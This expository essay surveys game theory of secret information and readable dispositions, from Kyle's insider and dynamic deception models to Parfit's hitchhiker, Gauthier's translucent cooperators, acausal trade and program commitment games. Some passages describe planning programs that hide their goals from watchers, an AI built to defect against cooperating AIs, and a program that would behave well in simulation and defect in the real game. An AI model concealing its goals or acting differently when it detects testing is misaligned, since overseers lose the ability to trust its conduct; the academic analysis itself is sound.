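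Suppose a share has an expected value of $50 with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider trades 100 shares for each dollar of difference between the share's true value and $50. If she knows the share is worth $60, she buys 1,000. On average this raises the price to $55, and she makes $5,000.

The market makers began with a variance of 100 for the share's value, and seeing the total order reduces it to 50. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* shows that in the one-period model the remaining variance is always D²/2, half the initial variance, so the price reveals half of what the informed trader knows, however large the noise. If noise trading doubles, she uses the extra camouflage to trade twice as much. Her profit doubles, and the price reveals as much as before.

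She chooses her order after learning v, which is an interim choice. We can ask whether she would pick a different rule if she could announce one in advance. Suppose she trades b times as much as the formula says, and the market makers know it. Her average profit is then

N D b/(1 + b²),

which is highest when b is 1. In the example she would average $5,000 with Kyle's rule, and $4,000 if she traded either half or twice as much. So among rules of this form, a promise would gain her nothing. The reason is that the price responds most strongly to orders when b is 1. Near that peak, a small change in her rule hardly changes the way in which market makers read an order, so it costs her nothing that interim choice treats their reading as fixed.

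### How long an edge lasts

An insider who trades only once has no later profits to protect. In *Dynamic Deception*, Anderson and Smith (2013) add noise and impatience to one of Aumann and Maschler's games and ask how fast the informed player uses up her advantage.

In one example, an attacker planning an invasion divides her resources between two landing sites. One site suits her forces better, and only she knows which. She gains by preparing where the defender is weak, and there is an additional gain from preparing at the site that suits her. The invasion will begin when the weather allows, which nobody can predict. Until then, the defender's observations of her preparations are blurred by random noise.

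If he could see them clearly and she were perfectly patient, her secret would be worthless, as in the first game. She would have to prepare in the same way whichever site suited her. How far she departs from this depends on what Anderson and Smith call the deception parameter,

rσ²/M²,

where r measures her impatience, σ² is the variance of the noise and M is the amount of her resources. The impatience r is the interest rate plus the rate at which the game may suddenly end.

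When the parameter is 1 or more, she acts as if the game had only one round. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that site A is better. If A is better, she puts everything into A. If B is better, she leans towards B only a quarter as strongly as she could. On average, the defender then expects her to lean towards neither site. When the parameter is below 1, she still puts everything into the better site if he is confident enough that the other one is better, but over a middle range of beliefs she commits only partly, whichever site is better.

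She earns money from her secret by acting on it, and the defender gradually learns it from her actions. Anderson and Smith find that the expected time until he is completely certain is infinite, because he learns more slowly as he gets closer to the truth. But she makes most of her profit much sooner. If he starts undecided, he can expect her to have collected 99 per cent of the secret's value after a little more than 1.5/r years. With r at 10 per cent a year, that is about 15 years. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and an additional 10 per cent yearly risk that the game ends, it is about ten years.

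These durations are for the limiting case where her resources are unbounded, and in that limit they don't depend on how noisy his view is. As with Kyle's insider, more noise lets her act more boldly, so he learns just as quickly.

Anderson and Smith compare their estimate with real deceptions. Charles Ponzi's scheme lasted two years, Enron falsified its accounts from the early 1990s to 2001, and Bernard Madoff deceived his clients for about 15 years. The comparison gives the model little support. The match with Madoff depends on choosing 10 per cent for r, since 5 per cent would give 30 years. The list also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Finally, most of Madoff's clients didn't suspect they were in a contest, while the defender in the model knows what sort of opponent he has and draws the right conclusion from everything he sees.

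In ordinary decision problems, a very small amount of information is often worth almost nothing, so people should buy a lot of it or none. In this model, a little spying can be worth its cost when the defender is undecided and the deception parameter is below about 8, because even a little intelligence makes the attacker exploit her secret less. If she can pay to make his view noisier, for instance with diversions, and the parameter is small, she should spend the most when he thinks the two sites equally likely. Hiding her acts changes his mind less once he leans strongly one way.

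### Hiding a goal from a watcher

Designers of robots and planning programs face a similar problem, since a route can reveal its destination. Most research in this area tries to make goals easier to infer. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a program that plans a path through a maze while tracking what a watcher, who sees only some of the cells, believes about its goal. The program models the watcher as expecting a short route to one of several possible goals, with occasional mistakes, and updating his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

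In one maze, a program with the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times before it took the hidden path to the goal. This made the journey longer but left the watcher in less doubt. In a smaller maze, the program could give him information by staying out of sight. He expected to see it in a particular cell if it was heading for the middle goal, so he thought that goal less likely when the cell stayed empty.

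The same method can hide a goal if the program gets more reward when the watcher is uncertain. Lepers and colleagues point out that a program rewarded only for concealment may stand still and never reach the goal. They also note that the method assumes the watcher doesn't know he may be facing a trick. They write that dropping this assumption would typically require game theory, which they leave aside.

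Whether a detour hides a traveller's goal depends on what the watcher assumes about her policy. Suppose she is equally likely to want the left or the right exit, and he thinks that people set off towards the exit they want nine times in ten. If she always sets off the wrong way and turns back later, he gives her true goal a probability of only 10 per cent each time, because he is wrong about her policy. If he knows that she always starts the wrong way, her first step reveals her goal with certainty, and the detour hides nothing. Against such a watcher, the best she can do is set off in the same direction whatever her goal, which leaves him at 50 per cent.

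A watcher may begin with the wrong idea and correct it. Suppose he is at first 95 per cent confident that the traveller is straightforward, and sees a 5 per cent chance that she sets off in the wrong direction on nine trips in ten. She has a new goal on every trip and sets off in the wrong direction each time, and he sees where she ends up.

| Trip | Probability he gives to her being deceptive | Probability he gives to her true goal after her first step |
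|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 14% |
| Second | 32% | 36% |
| Third | 81% | 75% |

By the third trip, she would do better to choose her first step by tossing a coin. Her goal changes every time, so the watcher is learning her policy rather than a fixed secret like the one in Aumann and Maschler's games. Once he knows her policy, he can work out all her later goals too.

Researchers have begun to study more capable observers. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) notes that earlier methods assumed a passive observer, and considers one who can interfere with the traveller's surroundings. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies repeated journeys watched by an observer who learns. If the observer can block a road, a false start may lead him to close one the traveller doesn't need, though if he has learned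 her habits, he will close the road she plans to use.

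## Agents whose dispositions can be read

An observer who has learned how a traveller decides can predict trips she hasn't planned yet. If the traveller wants to hide her route, that knowledge can only hurt her. But an agent sometimes needs other people to know how she decides, because they won't deal with her otherwise. Her type is then her disposition, meaning whether she keeps promises, returns favours or gives in to threats.

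### The hitchhiker in the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known case in 1984. A traveller's car has broken down in a desert, and a passing driver will take her to town only if he expects a reward. She has no money with her, so she can't pay until they arrive. In the online essay *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both are entirely selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces. He asks whether she will pay him $100 from a cash machine in town. She knows she will have no reason to pay once she gets there, but she says yes anyway. He sees that she is lying and drives off without her.

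In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a driver who reads faces perfectly will rescue a traveller from the desert only if she will pay him $1,000 in town. She values her life at $1,000,000. Under causal decision theory, she refuses to pay once in town because nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. Under evidential decision theory, she also refuses, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. The driver therefore leaves both travellers behind. An updateless traveller doesn't treat her arrival as settled. She compares the policy of paying, worth $999,000, with that of refusing, worth nothing, so she pays and lives. Yudkowsky counts this among the problems that timeless decision theory solves, but an agent who applies the timeless rule after conditioning on her arrival will also refuse.

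Real drivers sometimes misjudge travellers. Suppose a driver judges each traveller correctly with probability a, and takes only those he expects to pay. A traveller who would pay gets a × $999,000 on average, and one who would refuse gets (1 − a) × $1,000,000.

| Driver's accuracy | Average for a traveller who would pay | Average for a traveller who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $999,000 | $0 |
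| 90% | $899,100 | $100,000 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 |

If the fee is a fraction k of what her life is worth to her, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy a is above 1/(2 − k). Here the threshold is about 50.03 per cent, so he need only predict slightly better than chance. If he asked for $500,000, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Travellers who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay however accurate he is, so they reach town only when he misjudges them.

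The driver's judgement also has to be reliable enough to be worth acting on. Suppose the trip costs him $500, a traveller who pays gives him $1,000, he is right 60 per cent of the time, and half of all stranded travellers would pay. A traveller who looks honest to him has a 60 per cent chance of paying, so he expects $600 and takes her. If only one traveller in ten would pay, one who looks honest has just a 14 per cent chance of paying, and he drives past everyone. He would then have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to stop for anyone. Whether an honest traveller gets a ride therefore depends on how many other travellers are honest, as well as on how honest she looks.

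Many philosophers accept that she would be better off as someone who pays, yet deny that paying is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes this as standard lore and gives blackmail as an example. Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion. If he exposed the blackmail instead of paying, both would suffer, and he would lose more than the hush money. She foresees that he will pay, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

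### Gauthier's translucent people

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that such dispositions are rational after all. His main example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that Gauthier calls a player transparent if others can see her intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are that easy to read, but they may be partly readable, or "translucent", and a firm or country that has to deliberate in public may be more transparent than a person.

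In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always defects. A constrained maximiser, or conditional cooperator, cooperates with people she takes to be like herself and defects against everyone else. A player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a defector meets one, the defector exploits her with probability q. Anyone who isn't exploited gets at least 1/3, so we can measure gains and losses relative to 1/3.

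- A conditional cooperator gains 1/3 when she meets another and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a defector exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her average is 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.
- A defector gains 2/3 when she exploits a conditional cooperator, which has probability rq. Her average is 1/3 + 2rq/3.

Conditional cooperation pays better when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which rearranges to

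p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, p must be more than three times q. When p is exactly three times q, as with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, both dispositions have an average payoff of 0.4.

| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | Value that p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 |

Suppose people gradually adopt whichever disposition does better. If p is three times q, conditional cooperation spreads when more than half the population has it and dies out when less than half does. If p is less than twice q, it dies out however common it is at the start.

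*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds accidental exploitation, which happens when one conditional cooperator recognises another who fails to recognise her. With Gauthier's payoffs, she loses 1/3 by cooperating and the other gains 2/3. If each conditional cooperator independently recognises another with probability s, a meeting between two of them is worth 1/3 + s/3 to each on average, so the condition is the same as before with s in place of p.

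### Signals that are hard to fake

An agent gains 2/3 when a conditional cooperator takes it for another conditional cooperator, whether the agent then cooperates or defects. Defectors therefore have as much reason to look trustworthy as cooperators do. Appearance can distinguish the two only if looking trustworthy is harder for defectors, as schooling is harder for less productive workers in Spence's model of the labour market.

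The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions meet this requirement. People have little voluntary control over blushing, some facial muscles and the pitch of the voice, so someone who feels guilt and sympathy shows signs of them that a person without those feelings can't easily copy. The same feelings give her a reason to keep her word. If the hitchhiker would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the guilt of breaking her promise, she will pay in town even under causal decision theory, and she can honestly say so in the desert.

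Frank's theory predicts a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats. Studying strangers takes time and effort, so people stop doing it where nearly everyone is honest. Cheats then do well until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment in 1993 that tested whether people can predict who will cooperate and who will defect. Strangers talked in small groups, then went to separate rooms, where they played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what the others would do. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time. Predictions of defection were right 57 per cent of the time, much better than the 26 per cent expected from random guessing.

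But this accuracy may still be too low for Gauthier's argument. The figures imply that subjects recognised about 89 per cent of cooperators but also mistook about 60 per cent of defectors for cooperators, so s/q is about 1.5. It would have to exceed 2.35 with 74 per cent of the population cooperating, and 2 even if almost everyone cooperated. At the subjects' recognition rates, cooperating would have been worthwhile only if it gave the other player nearly four times what the cooperator gave up, whereas in Gauthier's example it gives twice as much. The comparison is rough, because a choice towards one partner isn't a fixed disposition. Conditional cooperators could also be choosier than the subjects and cooperate only with the most convincing partners. They would then miss more cooperators but might avoid even more defectors.

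Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies of lie detection and found that people correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, which makes s/q about 1.15. In 2016 Adam Sparks and colleagues found that people could predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance after a short conversation, but only if they knew about the game before they talked. The signs that give a defector away may therefore reflect a plan she has already made rather than a lasting character.

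Yet even this weak skill could save the hitchhiker. If the driver believes 61 per cent of honest promises and 53 per cent of false ones, a hitchhiker who would pay gets about $609,000 on average, and one who wouldn't gets $530,000. The one who pays gives up only a thousandth of what she stands to gain, so a slight advantage in looking honest is enough. The advantage has to be much larger in Gauthier's game, where a cooperator gives up half of what she gains from a partner who cooperates in return.

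### Players who expect others to notice

A player may also cooperate because she fears that someone will notice a change of plan. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study players who believe this could happen. In their example, two large firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small gain, and being sued costs a lot. Each firm has to discuss its plans with its board, and the decision may leak.

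Suppose a firm gains $1 million by suing and loses $20 million if it is sued, and each firm expects the other to hold back unless it learns of a planned lawsuit. Suing is then a mistake if the chance of the plan leaking is above 5 per cent. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

A causal reasoner can follow this argument, because her change of plan causes the leak and the leak causes the response. The argument doesn't help the hitchhiker in town, because the driver has already given him the ride and can no longer respond to what he sees.

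Halpern and Pass also work out what rational players might do if they can hold any belief about how others would react to a change of plan. They rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy, then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. In Gauthier's game, cooperating can bring as much as 2/3 and defecting as little as 1/3, so cooperation survives. Defection survives too, since it can bring 1 and cooperation can bring 0. Rational players who are translucent may therefore cooperate, but they don't have to. If a change of plan never affects what others do, only defection remains.

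Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the same idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers in laboratory games. Suppose a player can pay c to give her partner b. She thinks her partner will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switches to defecting, her partner will notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating brings βb − c on average, and defecting brings (1 − α)βb. She therefore cooperates when

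αβb > c.

With Gauthier's payoffs, b is twice c, so αβ must exceed 1/2. A player who is 74 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate would have to believe that her partner is at least 68 per cent likely to notice a switch. If b were ten times c, a likelihood of about 14 per cent would be enough.

By the same reasoning, larger groups might cooperate more. Suppose each player has a dollar, and every dollar given to a common pool returns 40 cents to each player. Giving a dollar costs the giver 60 cents net. If she keeps it, each of the others may notice and stop contributing. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.6, she expects to lose 4.8 cents per other player by keeping it, so she should give in a group of 14 or more. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which contributions did rise with the number of players.

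Players in these experiments usually sit at computers and never see each other, so nobody can notice a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they no longer apply. Gilovich and others found that people overestimate how well others can read them, and in particular how easily others can detect their lies. Capraro and Halpern also mention experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous, but a later analysis of many such experiments, by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017, found no overall effect on generosity.

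The results are also weak evidence for the model, because nobody measured α, and a player who simply cared about her partner would also cooperate more when b was high and c was low. If the model is right, though, people can cooperate because they think others can read them, even if others can't.

### Causal reasoners in disguise

A defector in a cooperative population has a large advantage if nobody can read an individual's disposition. Wei Dai used this fact in 2009 to challenge timeless decision theory. In his puzzle, Omega has built two AIs that follow the theory, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Someone else designs a third AI, and Omega's AIs read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play one prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it faces. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects,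 it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the third AI follows causal decision theory. Each timeless AI expects to face the other timeless AI half the time. Its counterpart will choose as it does, so it averages 2.5 if it cooperates and gets 1 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, and the causal AI defects and gets 6, whereas a timeless AI in its place would have got 5. Dai concludes that the designer should submit a causal AI, whichever theory the designer follows. This troubles supporters of timeless reasoning, who had hoped that no agent who reasoned their way would want to build one that reasoned differently.

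Causal reasoners keep their advantage in a large population. If a share h of the population are causal reasoners and nobody can tell who they are, timeless agents average 5(1 − h) by cooperating. They keep cooperating as long as h is below 80 per cent, since they would get only 1 by defecting. Causal reasoners average 6 − 5h, which is 1 more. When one agent in ten is a causal reasoner, the averages are 4.5 and 5.5. If the more successful kind multiplies, the causal share grows to 80 per cent, cooperation collapses, and everyone gets 1. This is the case in Gauthier's model where p equals q, so cooperators can't tell defectors from other cooperators.

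Yudkowsky suggested in reply that timeless AIs might defect whenever someone submits a causal AI, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. Such a threat can influence a designer but not a random mutation, and in a mixed population the timeless agents would lose by carrying it out. Another reply is that the causal AI profits from belonging to a small group whose choices the majority doesn't match. Two rival groups of timeless agents could produce the same result if the smaller group could defect without affecting what the larger one did. But a single timeless agent among causal reasoners gains nothing from being rare, because everyone defects.

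### Whether readability can be assumed

The economist Ken Binmore thinks Gauthier's argument assumes what it most needs to explain, a mistake he calls the "transparent disposition fallacy" in *Playing Fair* (1994). Gauthier supposes that people can bind themselves to a disposition and that others can see which one they have. People with these abilities would be playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, and without them a rational person will try to look like a conditional cooperator and then defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Binmore among critics who think that cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is a problem with no solution, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

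Gauthier replies that his argument requires only translucency, not full transparency, and that people plainly aren't opaque to each other. He adds that people can partly control how readable they are. Conditional cooperators have reason to get better at judging others and at making their own sincerity easy to see, because they benefit from both skills.

His payoffs show how strong those reasons are. When half the population are conditional cooperators, a defector whose better disguise raises q by 0.1 in her own encounters gains 0.033 on average, while a conditional cooperator whose vigilance lowers q by 0.1 gains 0.017. When three quarters are conditional cooperators, the defector gains six times as much as the vigilant cooperator. Disguise therefore becomes more valuable, and vigilance less so, as conditional cooperators become more common. This favours Binmore's objection and fits Frank's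 prediction of a lasting mixture. Cooperators can respond by becoming easier to recognise, and a 0.1 increase in recognition benefits a cooperator as much as a 0.1 increase in disguise benefits a defector. But this helps only if defectors can't copy what cooperators do to be recognised.

Even if others can see a player's intention perfectly, they may have no reason to expect her to carry it out if she will gain by ignoring it, a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) summarises Gauthier's answer, which is that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than to maximise one's utility each time. Gauthier then argues that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. A critic can accept that the disposition is rational but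 deny that this makes the act rational, just as a sceptic can agree that Alice should want to be someone who hides Low cards and still tell her to show the one in her hand.

The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the difficulty by asking how to design agents that do well against many kinds of opponent. A program's disposition is fixed before it acts, so its designer only needs to compare in advance how well different dispositions would do. This doesn't settle whether a person can make herself into such an agent.

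Franssen also argues that Gauthier's comparison applies only to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. She can treat r as fixed when she chooses her disposition, but if everyone is choosing, r depends on what they all choose. When p is more than twice q, a population of conditional cooperators has no reason to change, and neither does a population of defectors. Gauthier's condition can therefore justify a cooperator who already lives among others like her, but it can't show that rational people would all become cooperators.

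### Who gains from being readable

Suppose three quarters of a population are conditional cooperators with Gauthier's payoffs, and the rest are defectors. If everyone can read everyone else perfectly, the cooperators average 0.58 and the defectors 0.33. If nobody can read anyone and the conditional cooperators cooperate with every stranger, they average 0.50 and the defectors 0.83. Opacity therefore lowers each cooperator's average by 0.08 and raises each defector's by 0.50. But a defector gains from opacity only while others cooperate with strangers, because where everyone defects she gets 0.33 whether or not they can read her.

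People gain from being readable when others treat them better for what they see, which usually requires a disposition that responds to how others act. Kindness alone isn't enough, because someone who cooperates with everyone, whatever they do, invites exploitation by anyone who can see this. Donald would like to hide his willingness to pay a blackmailer, while someone who would expose the blackmailer whatever the consequences would want others to know that.

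The hitchhiker wants the driver to read only part of her disposition. She needs him to see that she keeps her bargains, but if he can also see that she would agree to pay up to $1,000,000, he can ask for almost that much. She would be safer from such a demand if he could see that she would rather stay in the desert than pay more than $1,000. But if he just as visibly refused to make the trip for less than $2,000, he would leave her there.

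## Cooperation and bargaining with agents who only predict you

The driver in the desert could look at the hitchhiker's face, but two agents may be able to cooperate without any contact. Suppose two civilisations are too far apart for any signal to ever pass between them. One cares most about music and the other about gardens, and each values what it loves wherever in the universe it exists. If each makes some of what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same, both may end up better off. Philosophers and AI researchers call this *acausal trade*.

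An agent's partner may know her policy, but he never sees what she does, so her action can't reveal her type to him. She therefore doesn't have to pool, or act the same way whatever her type, to keep it secret. She still has to decide whether her action should depend on her type, because he decides how to treat her by predicting her whole policy.

### Helping when it is expensive

Suppose two distant agents can each help the other. An agent who receives help gains 3, and an agent who gives it loses either 1 or 2. The two amounts are equally likely, each agent's loss is independent of the other's, and each agent knows only her own. The agents reason so similarly that they always make the same choice when they would lose the same amount by helping.

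| Policy that both agents follow | Average with cost 1 | Average with cost 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help only when it costs 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Always help | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

A causal decision theorist never helps, since her help can't cause anyone to help her. An evidential decision theorist helps if her cost is 1. Half the time she faces a counterpart with the same cost, and her choice is evidence of what that counterpart will do, so helping raises the benefit she expects to receive by 1.5. If her cost is 2, she refuses, because helping still raises that benefit by only 1.5. Two evidential reasoners therefore average 1, although they would average 1.5 if both always helped.

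Before she knew her cost, she would have wanted to help whether it was 1 or 2. Helping when it is 2 lowers her average payoff by 1, because she has that cost only half the time. In return, a counterpart with a cost of 2 helps her whatever her own cost is, which raises her average payoff by 1.5. Half of that gain goes to her counterfactual self with a cost of 1, whom she stops counting once she knows that her cost is 2. An updateless agent keeps counting that self and always helps.

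As in the card game, the better policy requires one type to accept a loss so that another can gain. But here nobody draws conclusions from what she does, so the conflict between interim and ex ante choice doesn't depend on leakage.

The evidential reasoners would do worse if both costs were public. An agent with a cost of 1 who faced one with a cost of 2 would have no reason to expect matching choices, and neither would help. Agents would help only in the half of pairings where their costs were equal, and their average payoff would fall from 1 to 0.75. When costs are private, an agent with a cost of 1 helps even if the other agent's cost is 2, because she doesn't know that their costs differ.

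Whether she should refuse also depends on how much her choice reveals about counterparts whose costs differ from hers. Suppose her cost is 2, and helping rather than refusing raises by m the probability that a counterpart with a cost of 1 helps. She then gains 1.5 + 1.5m before subtracting her cost, so she should help if m is above 1/3.

### A model with many distant partners

The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason much as humans do. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, asks when such agents should take one another's goals into account. In his model, each of n agents lives in a separate part of the universe, and her type consists of her values and her circumstances. He assumes that an agent's payoff is the sum of what each agent produces for her. If everyone follows the same policy, an agent of type t expects

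u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) u(t′, t), summed over every type t′,

where u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ produces for one of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent's having type t′. If n is large, the first term hardly matters, and almost everything she gets comes from agents she will never meet.

Treutlein calculates payoffs after each agent has learned her type, so that agents in the model can have different beliefs, but doesn't settle whether agents should update on their types. In a standard Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each agent treats the others' choices as independent of her own, so everyone pursues her own goals at home. Treutlein therefore uses a *dependency equilibrium*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a shared belief about everyone's choices under which each act an agent might take is at least as good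 as any other, given what taking it would indicate about the others' choices.

Treutlein proves that a policy can be a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as much as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium does. Always helping meets this condition in the two-cost example, because it gives the types payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 0. It is supported by the belief that if one agent refuses, everyone will refuse, whatever their costs. This belief sets m at 1, whereas the evidential reasoner who refused had set it at 0. But helping only when the cost is low also meets the condition, and so does never helping. Treutlein acknowledges that the theorem does little to narrow down what agents should expect of one another.

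The number of partners can also matter. In another of his examples, an agent can produce 2 units of value for each of two equally common types, or 3 for her own type and none for the other. Suppose she expects everyone to choose as she does. With one partner, cooperating gives her 4 and pursuing only her own type's goals gives her 4.5. With ten partners, cooperating gives her 22 and the alternative gives her 18. Cooperating reduces what she produces for her own type by 1, but increases what she gets from each partner by 0.5 on average.

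The gains shrink quickly if each type thinks the other is rare. Suppose an agent divides her resources between two goals, and spending an amount x on either goal produces √x of value. Let q be the probability each type assigns to any distant agent being of the other type. In the best symmetric deal, each agent spends a share q²/(q² + (1 − q)²) of her resources on the other type's goal.

| Probability of the other type (q) | Share spent on the other type's goal | Gain over no deal |
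|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When q falls, each agent expects fewer partners of the other type, and each of those partners also does less for her. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because extra resources put toward one's own goal then lose their value sooner.

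The agents must also settle on the same deal without talking. Treutlein shows that they leave possible gains unused unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. He suggests that they might converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. But it isn't clear what that would be, since there are no actual talks to break down. Some agents may also do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein gives a case in which no compromise is stable if the agents left out of such a group simply pursue their own goals, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

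### Agents nobody expects

A hitchhiker who is more honest than most people can hope that the driver will see it in her face. In *Acausal trade*, a series of online posts, Armstrong points out that an unusual agent can't hope for this with distant partners. They can only estimate how likely different kinds of agents are to exist, and she can't tell them that she does. They therefore produce very little for agents like her, so she has little reason to produce anything for them.

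If only one agent in 100 had a cost of 2, an evidential reasoner with that cost would expect just 0.03 in return for helping. An updateless agent would still help, but this would raise her average payoff across the two possible costs only from 1.98 to 1.99.

Armstrong also imagines a large group of people with the same values, one of whom will decide how the group treats distant agents. The person chosen happens to be someone whose reasoning is unconnected with everyone else's. She can refuse to trade without changing how distant agents treat the group, because they based their predictions on the others. The group can't plan to exploit this, because choosing such a person would then no longer be unlikely. Armstrong adds that if every agent is unusual enough, and their goals differ enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

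### Disclosing a secret only to those who won't use it

Agents who can inspect each other have more options. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study whether private information must still cause damaging failures when the bargainers are computer programs that can read one another's code. They use a war to illustrate the obstacle.

Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 from war if strong and 0.1 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the army is strong. If it offers 0.1, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 averages 0.74. If it offers 0.7, either type accepts and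 country 1 gets 0.3. It therefore offers 0.1.

A strong country could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is the weak point in its defences. Country 1 would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but wouldn't risk one on a guess. A strong country that let the inspectors in would receive an offer of 0.7, no better than war, and then be attacked. So it keeps them out, and the unravelling that exposes sellers of poor products never starts.

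In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a *conditional commitment device* that reads the other players' devices before it discloses anything or acts. The agreed device discloses its player's type only to the players who also submitted that device. If everyone submitted it, it also carries out the agreed plan, which may depend on all their types. If someone submitted a different device, it punishes that player.

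In the example, the two countries could agree that if country 2 is strong, it gets 0.8 of the territory and country 1 keeps 0.2. Each then gets 0.1 more than it would from war. Country 1 learns where the weak point is only after committing not to attack it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach an outcome in equilibrium exactly when some joint plan produces it and each type of each player expects at least as much as she could get if the others punished her without revealing their own secrets. This covers every efficient outcome that gives each type that minimum. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no type could gain by passing for another. The plan above fails that test, because a weak country would claim to be strong to get 0.8. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because their devices disclose types verifiably.

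Disclosure has to be conditional. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives examples where players can reach an efficient outcome with conditional disclosure but not with the ordinary ability to prove their types. A device that disclosed its owner's secret to everyone would also let the player she was trying to punish exploit her.

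Two programs that would behave identically might differ in a line of code and so fail to recognise each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt a program that Caspar Oesterheld designed for the prisoner's dilemma. This program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. The simulated opponent may simulate it in turn, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain of simulations ends.

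In the new version, cooperating means disclosing one's type and carrying out the agreed plan. The programs share a source of random numbers so that all the simulations stop together. They get no information about their depth in the chain, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. A player who submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent.

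Letting others read the code may leak the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information separately from the rules for using it. Alternatively, copies of the programs could inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if one of them tries to send out something another has refused to disclose. Each player must also be able to verify that the code she read is the code that will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough for this today.

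### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some agreements require much less insight into the other side. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies *ex post verifiable* commitments, which are promises whose breach others can detect from the players' actions. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce them without anyone needing to know how the players reached their decisions.

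In the main example, two countries dispute control of a newly navigable seaway. Each either sends its navy or merely announces a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both merely announce claims, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each. The countries may be unable to agree on a single outcome, because each may hope for 5 or want the other to believe that it does.

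They can instead promise to play a "token game" first. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and these choices determine what they then do at sea, sometimes with the help of a public lottery. The lotteries can include claims to the whole seaway. Neither country would otherwise make such a claim, but the total is larger when both do and only one sends its navy.

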